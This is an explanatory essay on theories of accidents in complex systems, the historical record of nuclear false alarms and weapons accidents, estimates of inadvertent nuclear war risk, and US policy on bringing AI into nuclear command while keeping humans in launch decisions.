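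The organizations the Berkeley group studied also had advantages that nuclear command lacks. La Porte and a colleague described them as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and fairly stable technology. Carrier aviation changed slowly over about 75 years, whereas the Pentagon is replacing many parts of nuclear command at once. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when flights could be postponed because of bad weather. Nuclear command would face its hardest test in a crisis, when it could not postpone operations.

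The most impressive military example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy program to keep submarines from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that no submarine was lost to hull failure in the program's first 45 years. They credit its narrow aim, which rarely conflicts with other goals because flooding is disastrous for the mission as well as the crew. Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion is fairly similar, because such an explosion would help nobody. Responding to a warning of an attack is different, because extra caution about false alarms could slow the response to a real one.

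The evidence for high reliability theory also has a selection problem. The Berkeley group chose organizations that already had good records, so its studies can't show that the practices it observed caused the success. Roberts suggested counting how often an organization could have had a catastrophe but didn't, and calling it highly reliable if the count reached the tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that almost any hazardous organization still in business would pass. They also argue that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are loosely coupled, so their good records fit Perrow's theory.

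In the group's defense, Bourrier points out that its original definition covered only organizations that society does not allow to fail. Nuclear command faces that demand but does not necessarily meet it. Rochlin came to think that "reliability-seeking" would have been a better name for such organizations.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's objection is more damaging to Perrow because she accepts much of his diagnosis. She and her colleagues agree that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, and that backups can make matters worse. But they disagree with his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he reached it by treating backups and similar protective devices as the only way to make a system safer.

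Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or put more slack between its parts. If two plugs have different shapes, a technician can't connect the wrong wires, and the system is no more complex than before. Some measures work against causes that nobody foresaw. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful even if nobody predicted how the ship would sink. Similarly, a delay before a nuclear launch would help against a mistaken warning, whatever had caused the mistake.

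Leveson's favorite illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the accident had probably happened in four steps:

1. The lander unfolded its legs during its descent.
2. The movement produced brief false signals in the leg sensors, which was normal and expected.
3. The software treated the signals as proof of landing, as its specifications required.
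4. It shut down the engines, and the lander crashed.

The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the engine software would interact. A second computer running the same software would have produced the same error.

Perrow defined accidents in terms of failures, so his theory doesn't strictly cover accidents caused by harmful interactions between working parts. Extending the theory to include them makes the danger it describes larger, since a system could then have an accident without any part failing.

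In Leveson's approach, safety means keeping a system within certain limits, and an accident happens when the controls fail to keep it there. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the system's current state and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. The lander's software had the wrong model when it registered a landing while the craft was still in the air, as did the operators at Three Mile Island when they believed the relief valve had closed. A mistaken warning of attack would also give a president the wrong model.

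Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes how analysts applied this approach to American missile defense in 2005. They wanted to prevent an accidental launch of an interceptor. They listed the commands that one part of the system could send to another, asked when each would be dangerous, and worked backward to find out how that could happen. Leveson explains the results with a fictional version of the system, in which one command prepares a launch station to fire. The analysts found several ways for the station to be ready when it shouldn't be:

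- Operators could turn off every setting that marked old radar tracks as inactive. If someone then entered a firing authorization by mistake, the system would prepare to fire with no threat present.
- When a launch station switched from simulated to live interceptors, a command meant for a test could reach it before the rest of the system registered the change.
- The commands to enable and disable firing traveled on separate channels. A delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" that was supposed to cancel it.

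In the first two cases, every component would have been working as intended. This is good evidence that people can discover such interactions without an accident. It doesn't show that the analysts found all of them, and Perrow could reply that the next accident will come from one they missed. Leveson reports that carmakers already use these methods widely and that the methods have proved much more powerful than older ones. But *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes scientific evaluations of the new tools, and comparisons with traditional ones, as just beginning.

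### Why Leveson would keep AI out

Leveson's 2019 essay credits "very conservative" engineering with preventing false alarms in nuclear command from leading to a loss. Her clearest example is the design of warheads, which relies on three principles and simple mechanical devices to prevent an accidental explosion. *Isolation* means putting barriers between the detonation system and stray electricity. *Incompatibility* means that the arming signal has a pattern that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. *Inoperability* means that in a fire or crash, a part essential for detonation stops working before the barriers fail. Designers also avoided software in these protections. Leveson notes that there was no nuclear explosion when American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland.

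A record without accidents doesn't show whether good design or luck prevented them. These principles also suit a warhead, which is safe when it does nothing, better than a warning system, which has to report a real attack quickly. Separating equipment and keeping it simple would help a warning system, but any failure would still have consequences.

Leveson thinks nuclear command will eventually have to use software in critical functions. She wants engineers to remove unnecessary complexity, prefer hardware where it is easier to check, and specify what software must do before anyone writes it. She believes this is possible because of the Space Shuttle's flight software, which NASA's teams planned and tested with great care and which had very few errors in flight.

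She would, however, prohibit AI in nuclear command because she considers it "unassurable". She believes that engineers cannot make it trustworthy enough now or in the foreseeable future, even with the new methods of analysis. This follows from her approach, though she doesn't argue it at length in the essay. To prevent a dangerous command, engineers need to know when a component might send it, and testing can't fully establish that for a learned component.

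Leveson's reasoning thus leads to a stricter conclusion about AI than Perrow's theory requires, even though she opposes his pessimism. His theory would allow a learned component that made nuclear command simpler or gave people more time, but Leveson would reject it because nobody could check it well enough. She is optimistic about complex systems because she thinks engineers can specify and analyze how their parts behave, so her optimism doesn't extend to parts they can't analyze.

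The rule may be too broad. Software that suggests maintenance dates for a radar is much less dangerous than software that decides whether a radar track is a missile, but the essay doesn't distinguish between them. Leveson's judgment also dates from 2019, and better ways of checking learned components would weaken it.

### What is left for judging nuclear command

The objections most weaken Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. If that means only that the chance of an accident is above zero, it is true of almost any technology and can't justify abandoning one. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, when two designs have the same hazard and do the same job, the one with more hidden interactions and less time for correction is probably more dangerous. Wolf's study of refineries supports this, and Leveson and colleagues call the basic argument about complexity "obvious and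 correct".

An analyst can apply the comparative claim to nuclear command without placing the whole system on a chart, by asking whether a proposed change creates connections that operators can't see and whether it leaves them more or less time to respond. The answers may differ for warheads and for early warning, so the analyst has to say which accident the change is supposed to prevent.

This is not enough to show that society should abandon nuclear weapons, because a redesign might still make them acceptably safe. Leveson thinks engineers know how to remove much of the complexity but doubts that the Defense Department will let them, given its "headlong plunge" toward more of it.

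## What the record of nuclear accidents and false alarms shows

No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has started a war. Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are both consistent with that record, so Scott Sagan examined how it came about. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he collected dangerous incidents in the American nuclear forces and compared them with each theory's predictions. High reliability theory predicted that close calls would be rare, backups would catch errors, and the military would learn from its mistakes. Perrow's normal accident theory predicted that close calls would be common, some backups would cause trouble, and officials would often explain failures away.

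Sagan considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because conditions seemed to favor safety. Political leaders had strong reasons to prevent an accidental war. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had ample money, and its crews trained constantly under military discipline, partly cut off from civilian life. Yet Sagan concluded that the history fitted the pessimists' theory better. According to Borrie, he found all the traits that the theory predicts in an accident-prone organization, along with many cases of indiscipline, alcoholism and drug abuse among people who worked with the weapons.

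### Four days in October 1962

Much of Sagan's evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Four incidents happened on consecutive days:

- *25 October.* A guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, thinking that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
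- *26 October.* At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC launched an Atlas missile on a test it had scheduled before the crisis, while crews were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles nearby. Nobody asked Washington first, according to a passage from Sagan in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).
- *27 October.* An American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight to collect air samples strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.
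- *28 October.* Radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. A satellite had come into view just as someone ran a test tape simulating an attack. NORAD learned of the mistake only after the predicted moment of impact had passed.

The radar incident is the closest to Perrow's idea of a system accident. Satellite passes and test tapes are both routine, but together they looked like a missile. The Atlas test launch went as planned and was dangerous only because of what else was happening. Michael Krepon observes in his Arms Control Wonk post that Moscow fortunately had no early-warning satellite that might have seen the launch.

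The incidents show that several errors of this kind could occur within days of each other, at a time when both sides were expecting an attack. They do not show that war was minutes away. The pilots in Wisconsin would have found no bombers to shoot at, and President Kennedy might well have waited after a report of one missile.

### The bomber over Thule

The dispute between the two theories centers on backups, and Sagan's most striking example is a bomber that SAC kept in the air near Thule, Greenland. The radar there would have been among the first to detect missiles crossing the Arctic. If it went silent, SAC would need to know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a communications line had failed, so a B-52 circled nearby for its crew to look. The plane carried hydrogen bombs because it also belonged to the force that SAC kept airborne and ready to attack.

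On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of the B-52 on this patrol. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan considered what SAC would have seen if the plane had hit the radar and one of the bombs had produced a nuclear blast:

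1. The radar would have stopped transmitting.
2. Sensors that the military had installed to detect a nuclear explosion at the base would have reported one.
3. SAC would have called the bomber to find out what had happened, and nobody would have answered.

This would have looked to officers in Nebraska like the start of a Soviet attack. The three sources of information were supposed to check each other, but a single crash could have produced all three signs of an attack. The backup would have caused the false alarm, since the hydrogen bombs were over the radar only because SAC had sent a bomber to watch it.

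The full sequence was unlikely, because the plane would have had to hit a small target and the bombs' safety design would have had to fail. The patrol may have done some good, since a crew that could see the radar was intact might have shown on another day that an alarm was false. Like Perrow's examples of safeguards that backfired, the Thule accident doesn't show whether the backup did more harm than good.

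### What Sagan added, and what he recommended

Perrow had explained accidents mainly by the structure of a system. Sagan added two ideas about the people who run it. The first is limited rationality, meaning that people in large organizations have partial information, inconsistent goals and too little attention for everything that matters. Nobody had connected the routine Atlas test in California with the crisis in Cuba, so the officers who let the test go ahead needn't have been reckless.

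The second idea is that groups inside an organization have interests that may conflict with safety. Borrie gives two examples. In the 1970s the Air Force resisted proposals from scientists at Sandia National Laboratory to put more safety devices in warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its aging, liquid-fueled Titan missiles in service longer than was safe, as bargaining chips for arms control talks.

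Hopkins's complaint that such additions replace Perrow's theory is partly fair, because the Air Force could have neglected safety devices in a simple system too. But the additions help explain why an organization might leave a system complex and tightly coupled after engineers have shown how to improve it.

Sagan did not recommend giving up nuclear weapons. He wanted the military to loosen the system by keeping fewer weapons ready for immediate use, and to accept safety reviews by outsiders. He also favored efforts to stop more countries from acquiring the weapons. Borrie quotes his view that the burden of proof should shift to people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely, and that they should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed." Sagan and Perrow could agree about accidents and still disagree about abandonment, which also depends on the drawbacks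 of the alternatives.

### The exercise that looked real: 9 November 1979

Two false alarms seven months apart are unusually well documented. Both began in NORAD's computers and reached the second of three levels of telephone conference that officers used to judge a warning. At the first level, a *missile display conference*, duty officers evaluated a doubtful signal. The second, a *threat assessment conference*, brought in more senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. The third, a *missile attack conference*, would have brought in the president.

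Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted these conferences for the Senate Armed Services Committee. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, about possible threats to North America. Of the four threat assessment conferences, two concerned real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet missile test, and two were prompted by the computer alarms. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

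On 9 November 1979, the alarm went as follows:

- *Start.* Screens at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command center and its alternate showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, puts it at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.
- *The next few minutes.* The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Missile crews went on heightened alert, and bomber crews went to their planes. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president.
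- *Three minutes.* The false data stopped, according to *November 9, 1979*, an entry on an Air Force history site.
- *Eight minutes.* NORAD judged that no attack was under way.

NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

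The complexity came from a common-mode connection, because NORAD tested its software on the same computers that warned of attacks. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. The false picture also went to several command posts at once. An officer who saw the same attack on another post's screen might have taken that as confirmation, although both screens showed NORAD's mistake.

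The response was tightly coupled to the warning. Bombers can escape an attack only if they take off before the missiles land, so crews had to prepare before anyone knew whether the warning was true. The sensors provided slack, because officers could check the warning with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Wright (2015) adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to be skeptical from the beginning. Relations were much worse within months, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

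The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter five days later that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, found the reply insulting and thought officials had become complacent about false alerts.

### A chip that wrote twos: June 1980

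The second alarm came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater describe the sequence:

1. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more.
2. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. The display cleared. SAC told the crews to turn off the engines but stay in their planes.
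4. The display then showed land-based missiles on their way. After another interval, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.
5. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference. By then all four command posts were convinced that the data were false.
6. The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.
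7. That conference set off a routine of its own. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave Hawaii, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

In the last two steps, tight coupling turned a measure meant to calm the situation into a further alert. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that about 100 B-52 crews had started their engines and that SAC also put missile crews on a higher state of alert. By Borning's account, the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds.

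NORAD left its equipment in the same configuration to see whether the fault would recur. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews went to their planes again. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that this time officers contained the alarm without convening a threat assessment conference.

Investigators traced both alarms to a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts saw different numbers of missiles.

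A chip failed, but that could not have caused the alarm alone. The alarm also required a test message that looked like a warning, computers that sent it without checking for errors, and NORAD staff who could not see what the computers were sending. None of these three conditions was a breakdown. As at Thule, the problem arose from a safeguard, because NORAD was sending the messages only to confirm that real warnings would get through.

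Several things gave the officers time to recognize the error. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, and the displays of that data showed no launches. The launches reported on the other screens followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts could compare their screens by telephone. If the chip had sent every post the same false but plausible warning, the officers would have found it harder to dismiss, though the direct displays would still have contradicted it.

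Sources disagree about which false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Reportedly, an aide phoned to tell him that 2,200 missiles were coming, then called back with the correction a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems likelier, because that alarm did come in the middle of the Washington night, and the aide, William Odom, described listening to the June conference as "eerie."

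### Did the military learn?

GAO considered both failures preventable. After the first, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test center so that exercise data could not reach the live system. After the second, it changed the format of the test messages, added software to check outgoing warnings, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

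These repairs were sensible, and they support Leveson's view that engineers can remove hazards without adding more backups. But the test center would not have prevented the chip failure. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in June 1980 that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert," and that people would have to catch it. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind the earlier alarms but that false events continued.

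Sagan thought the alarms resulted from how the military had designed parts of the command system, and that officials avoided this larger lesson by blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician. Brown's warning suggests that at least one senior official understood the risk of unrelated faults, though he still trusted the people watching the screens to prevent anything irreversible.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

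Soviet failures are much less well documented. The best known occurred just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched first one missile and then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

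The complexity was an interaction between the sun, the clouds and the satellite's position that the designers had not adequately allowed for. The coupling came from the short flight time of American missiles. Petrov's judgment and ground radar, which did not confirm the launches, provided slack. But relations were very tense that month because Soviet fighters had just shot down a Korean airliner.

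Petrov acted early in the warning process, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to launch. Popular accounts therefore overstate his role when they say, as they often do, that he alone prevented a war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, treat the alarm as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that went no further.

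### Goldsboro and Damascus

The journalist Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes many accidents with the weapons themselves. In 1961, two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One went through most of the steps toward detonation, and Borrie writes that a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion after every other safety system had failed. In September 1980, a technician dropped a tool in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, that held one of the aging Titan missiles the government had kept as bargaining chips. The tool punctured the missile and caused a fuel leak. The missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

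*MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Schlosser's book, cites a document Schlosser obtained that listed at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, credits the scientists and crews with preventing a full-scale explosion but is still surprised that none occurred.

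### Safeguards or luck?

The table shows what kept each of the main cases from becoming a catastrophe.

| Incident | What stopped it | Was that a planned safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | One switch held | Yes, but it was the last one |
| Fighters in Wisconsin, 1962 | An officer drove onto the runway | No |
| "Missile" from Cuba, 1962 | The predicted impact never came | No |
| Thule, 1968 | The plane missed the base, and the bombs produced no nuclear explosion | Partly, because of the bombs' design |
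| Exercise data, 1979 | Officers checked with the radar sites | Yes |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Officers compared NORAD's data with direct sensor data | Yes |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Petrov doubted it, and radar did not confirm it | Partly |
| Damascus, 1980 | The warhead did not detonate | Probably |

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence that safeguards worked. Independent sensors exposed both as false within minutes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people caught the machines' mistake. Borning, a computer scientist critical of military reliance on computers, agreed that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Perrow's claim that safeguards cannot keep up with unforeseen failures looks too strong here, because the sensors, a general check on false warnings, caught faults that nobody had predicted.

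The events of 1962 and 1968 fit the luck reading better. No procedure required an officer to drive onto the runway, and no safeguard kept the burning B-52 away from the radar. The single switch that prevented an explosion at Goldsboro supports both readings. Engineers install several safety devices so that one will still work if the others fail, and one did, but the bomb had almost no safety margin left.

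Luck may also have helped in the cases where safeguards worked. Sagan points out that the false alarms would have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one looked as if it might be heading toward the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches when SAC checked them.

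Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after officers recognized the data as false.

### How a crisis removes the slack

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken offers a way to reconcile the two readings. He argues that complexity makes the system safer against a single error in peacetime because each new layer of warning adds checks, and he thinks this is why the danger from any one failure had fallen over the previous 25 years. He does not extend this argument to several errors at once, because designers cannot prepare for all the ways people and machines might respond to them.

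His example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt and Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. American officers received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Because the reports arrived together, officers took them for parts of one operation. One American general reportedly feared that these events might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. In fact, the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

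Bracken expects alerts to make this worse. When forces go on alert, more aircraft and ships move, each side's sensors detect more activity, and commanders have less time to find harmless explanations. The other side may answer a precaution with one of its own. In 1978, two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American coast, and SAC dispersed bombers to other bases to show that it had noticed. The submarines withdrew, but Bracken thinks that in a crisis Moscow might have seen the same move as preparation for an attack.

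A crisis could also change how warnings were judged. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD weighed evidence during the Cold War. It gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about whether an attack was likely, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence could already point to an attack, so one false signal from a sensor might be enough to reach high confidence. NORAD was even prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, and a crash into the Thule radar would have caused that kind of loss.

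This limits how much the record can reassure anyone. The American checks worked well in 1979 and 1980, but there was no severe crisis at the time, and Borning notes that, as far as was publicly known, the two countries' command systems had never been on high alert at the same time. The four incidents in four days in 1962 are a small sample, but they happened during a severe crisis, when it matters most that the checks work.

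### What numbers can add

If the chance of nuclear war, p, is the same every year, the peaceful record sets an upper limit on it. The usual 95 percent limit is the value at which 80 peaceful years would have only a 5 percent probability:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.7 percent.

This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since any lower chance also fits the record. Assuming a constant chance is also unrealistic, because the risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in a calm year. The record may also mislead because a large enough war might leave nobody to do the calculation.

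Small yearly risks add up over time. The chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 31% | 85% |

Eighty years of peace cannot distinguish the first row from the second, though few people would regard the two as equally acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues tried to narrow the range by modeling one route to war, a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false warning. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. A false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the national leader, and the leader has to decide to launch. They gave each step a range of possible probabilities and ran the model 10,000 times with different values from those ranges. For false alarms they used American figures from 1977 to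 1983, when there were 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year. For the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis, they used 2 percent as the most likely value.

The model also quantifies the effect of slack. It assumes that an alarm takes a few minutes on average to resolve, most likely 3.5. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the decision time runs out is then e^(−w/3.5), where w is the decision time in minutes. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives typical American decision times under launch on warning of about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and about 3 minutes for submarine missiles. Those times leave 0.3 percent and roughly 40 percent of alarms unresolved, respectively. With the same sensors, a false alarm is therefore more than 100 times as likely to outlast the decision time for submarine missiles as for land-based ones.

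In the June 2013 preprint, which differs from the published version, the median estimated yearly chance of such a war was 0.9 percent and the mean was 2 percent. The middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a false warning outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

Much of this risk estimate depends on guesses about how leaders would behave. The model includes only one case in which a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false warning. In 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and Boris Yeltsin did not launch. Based on that case, the model's average chance that a leader would launch after a serious false warning in calm times is one in three. The model has no cases from a crisis, so it assumes that every probability of a launch from zero to one is equally likely,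 which averages one in two. Someone who thinks leaders would almost always wait could reasonably put the risk far lower.

The authors also acknowledge that their data on false alarms were about 30 years old and that they assumed Russia's warning system works much like the American one. They suspect that some inputs are too high, but also that the model may understate the total risk because it omits many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any single figure.

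Perrow's theory gives a reason to take the omissions seriously. A fault tree can include only the combinations of events that analysts have thought of, and it usually treats events as independent unless they specify a connection. An analyst drawing one for Thule in 1967 would probably have included the bomber as a safeguard against a mistaken warning and left out the possibility that the bomber could destroy the radar.

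## What official documents say about AI in nuclear command

The computers that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ran software that people had written line by line. Strategic Command now also uses software that learns from data. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they helped staff interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The statement doesn't show where AI is used. The commander linked the use of AI to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, so he may have meant ordinary staff work as well as missile warning.

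Military AI specialists Scharre and Depp (2026), however, write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that across the Pentagon as a whole, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to conventional planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Both accounts could be true, because Strategic Command could rely on AI for much of its analysis and still keep it out of the chain from the sensors to the president.

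### Where the United States is adding AI

In a defense law passed in December 2024, Congress listed the uses of AI it favored: securing strategic communications and early-warning networks, making planning more efficient, and building computer models of how warheads work. The list, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that doesn't order anyone to build anything.

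*Early warning.* Northrop Grumman's software for rejecting false missile tracks would take over some of the interpretation that people now do. Agahi also describes proposals for software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and for software that would look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest the sensor is broken. The second kind would have missed the faulty chip of June 1980, which was not in a sensor, unless the military had also applied it to outgoing messages.

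The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for intelligence fusion software. It would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data into one picture and find connections that analysts might miss. NORAD weighed these kinds of evidence separately during the Cold War.

AI might also be used "left of launch", military jargon for stopping a missile before it is fired, by sabotage, cyberattack or an air strike. In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, journalist Daniel Boguslaw argues that the military is building AI into the systems that predict launches and identify what to attack. This is his interpretation of contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks, and the Pentagon has not announced such a program in those terms. If he is right, officers would lose a check that worked in 1979 and 1980,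 because radar can't confirm a launch that hasn't happened yet.

The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy made better decision-support technology a goal. Klare's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020) describes this technology as software, then in its infancy, that would assess an enemy's intentions and work out responses for commanders to choose from. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) says AI is already entering decision support and targeting across the nuclear enterprise. But it cites the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where conventional rather than nuclear forces used AI.

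That evidence is relevant to nuclear command because conventional and nuclear command share equipment. In 2020 General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, said that a Pentagon project to link sensors and forces across all the services was "intertwined" with nuclear command, although some nuclear parts would have to stay separate. In October 2024 a later head of Strategic Command said AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Software bought for conventional operations could therefore influence what nuclear commanders see, even if nobody decided to put AI in nuclear command.

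Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is still making progress with AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Such software would look for intruders in the networks, not judge whether a nuclear attack was under way.

Congress expects AI to make nuclear planning more efficient and to reduce the risk of unintended damage. It also wants better models for stockpile stewardship, the program that keeps warheads reliable without test explosions. Neither use would take place during the few minutes after a warning. But planners prepare the strike options in the president's briefcase long before a crisis, so the planning software could affect which options a president has.

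The table gives the latest known stage of each American use.

| Function | Use of AI or automation | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Semi-automated detection and tracking | Fielded, not necessarily with learned components | Agahi |
| Early warning | Rejecting false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| Early warning | Matching heat signatures, finding faulty sensors | Proposed | Agahi |
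| Intelligence fusion | Interpreting data at Strategic Command | Fielded, exact uses unknown | Arms Control Association |
| Intelligence fusion | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned | Agahi |
| Decision support | Judging intentions and listing responses | Official goal since 2018, in its infancy in 2020 | Klare |
| Cyber defense | Protecting nuclear command networks | Under way, stage unknown | Scharre and Depp |
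| Planning and warhead upkeep | More efficient planning, models of warheads | Encouraged by Congress | AGORA |
| Launch authority | Choosing and ordering a response | Proposed by outsiders in 2019, rejected by a senior officer | Klare |

### American rules on launch authority

Two analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, made the proposal in the last row. They feared that faster weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI system that could detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces, with responses set in advance. Klare quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center and was otherwise an enthusiast for military AI, as answering "No. We do not" when asked whether the country needed such a system.

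Congress made that position a statement of policy in the 2024 law. Under it, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and the law mentions three: the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Read literally, the last phrase protects the steps people take to carry out a decision, such as turning launch keys. It presupposes a president's decision but does not limit the information or advice he may get from software beforehand. The section also sets no penalty and does not require reports to Congress.

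In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the next annual defense law. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

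Two other parts of the draft would help people judge the risk of accidents. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unexpected behavior and near misses in its autonomous and AI systems. Its operational testing office would have to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

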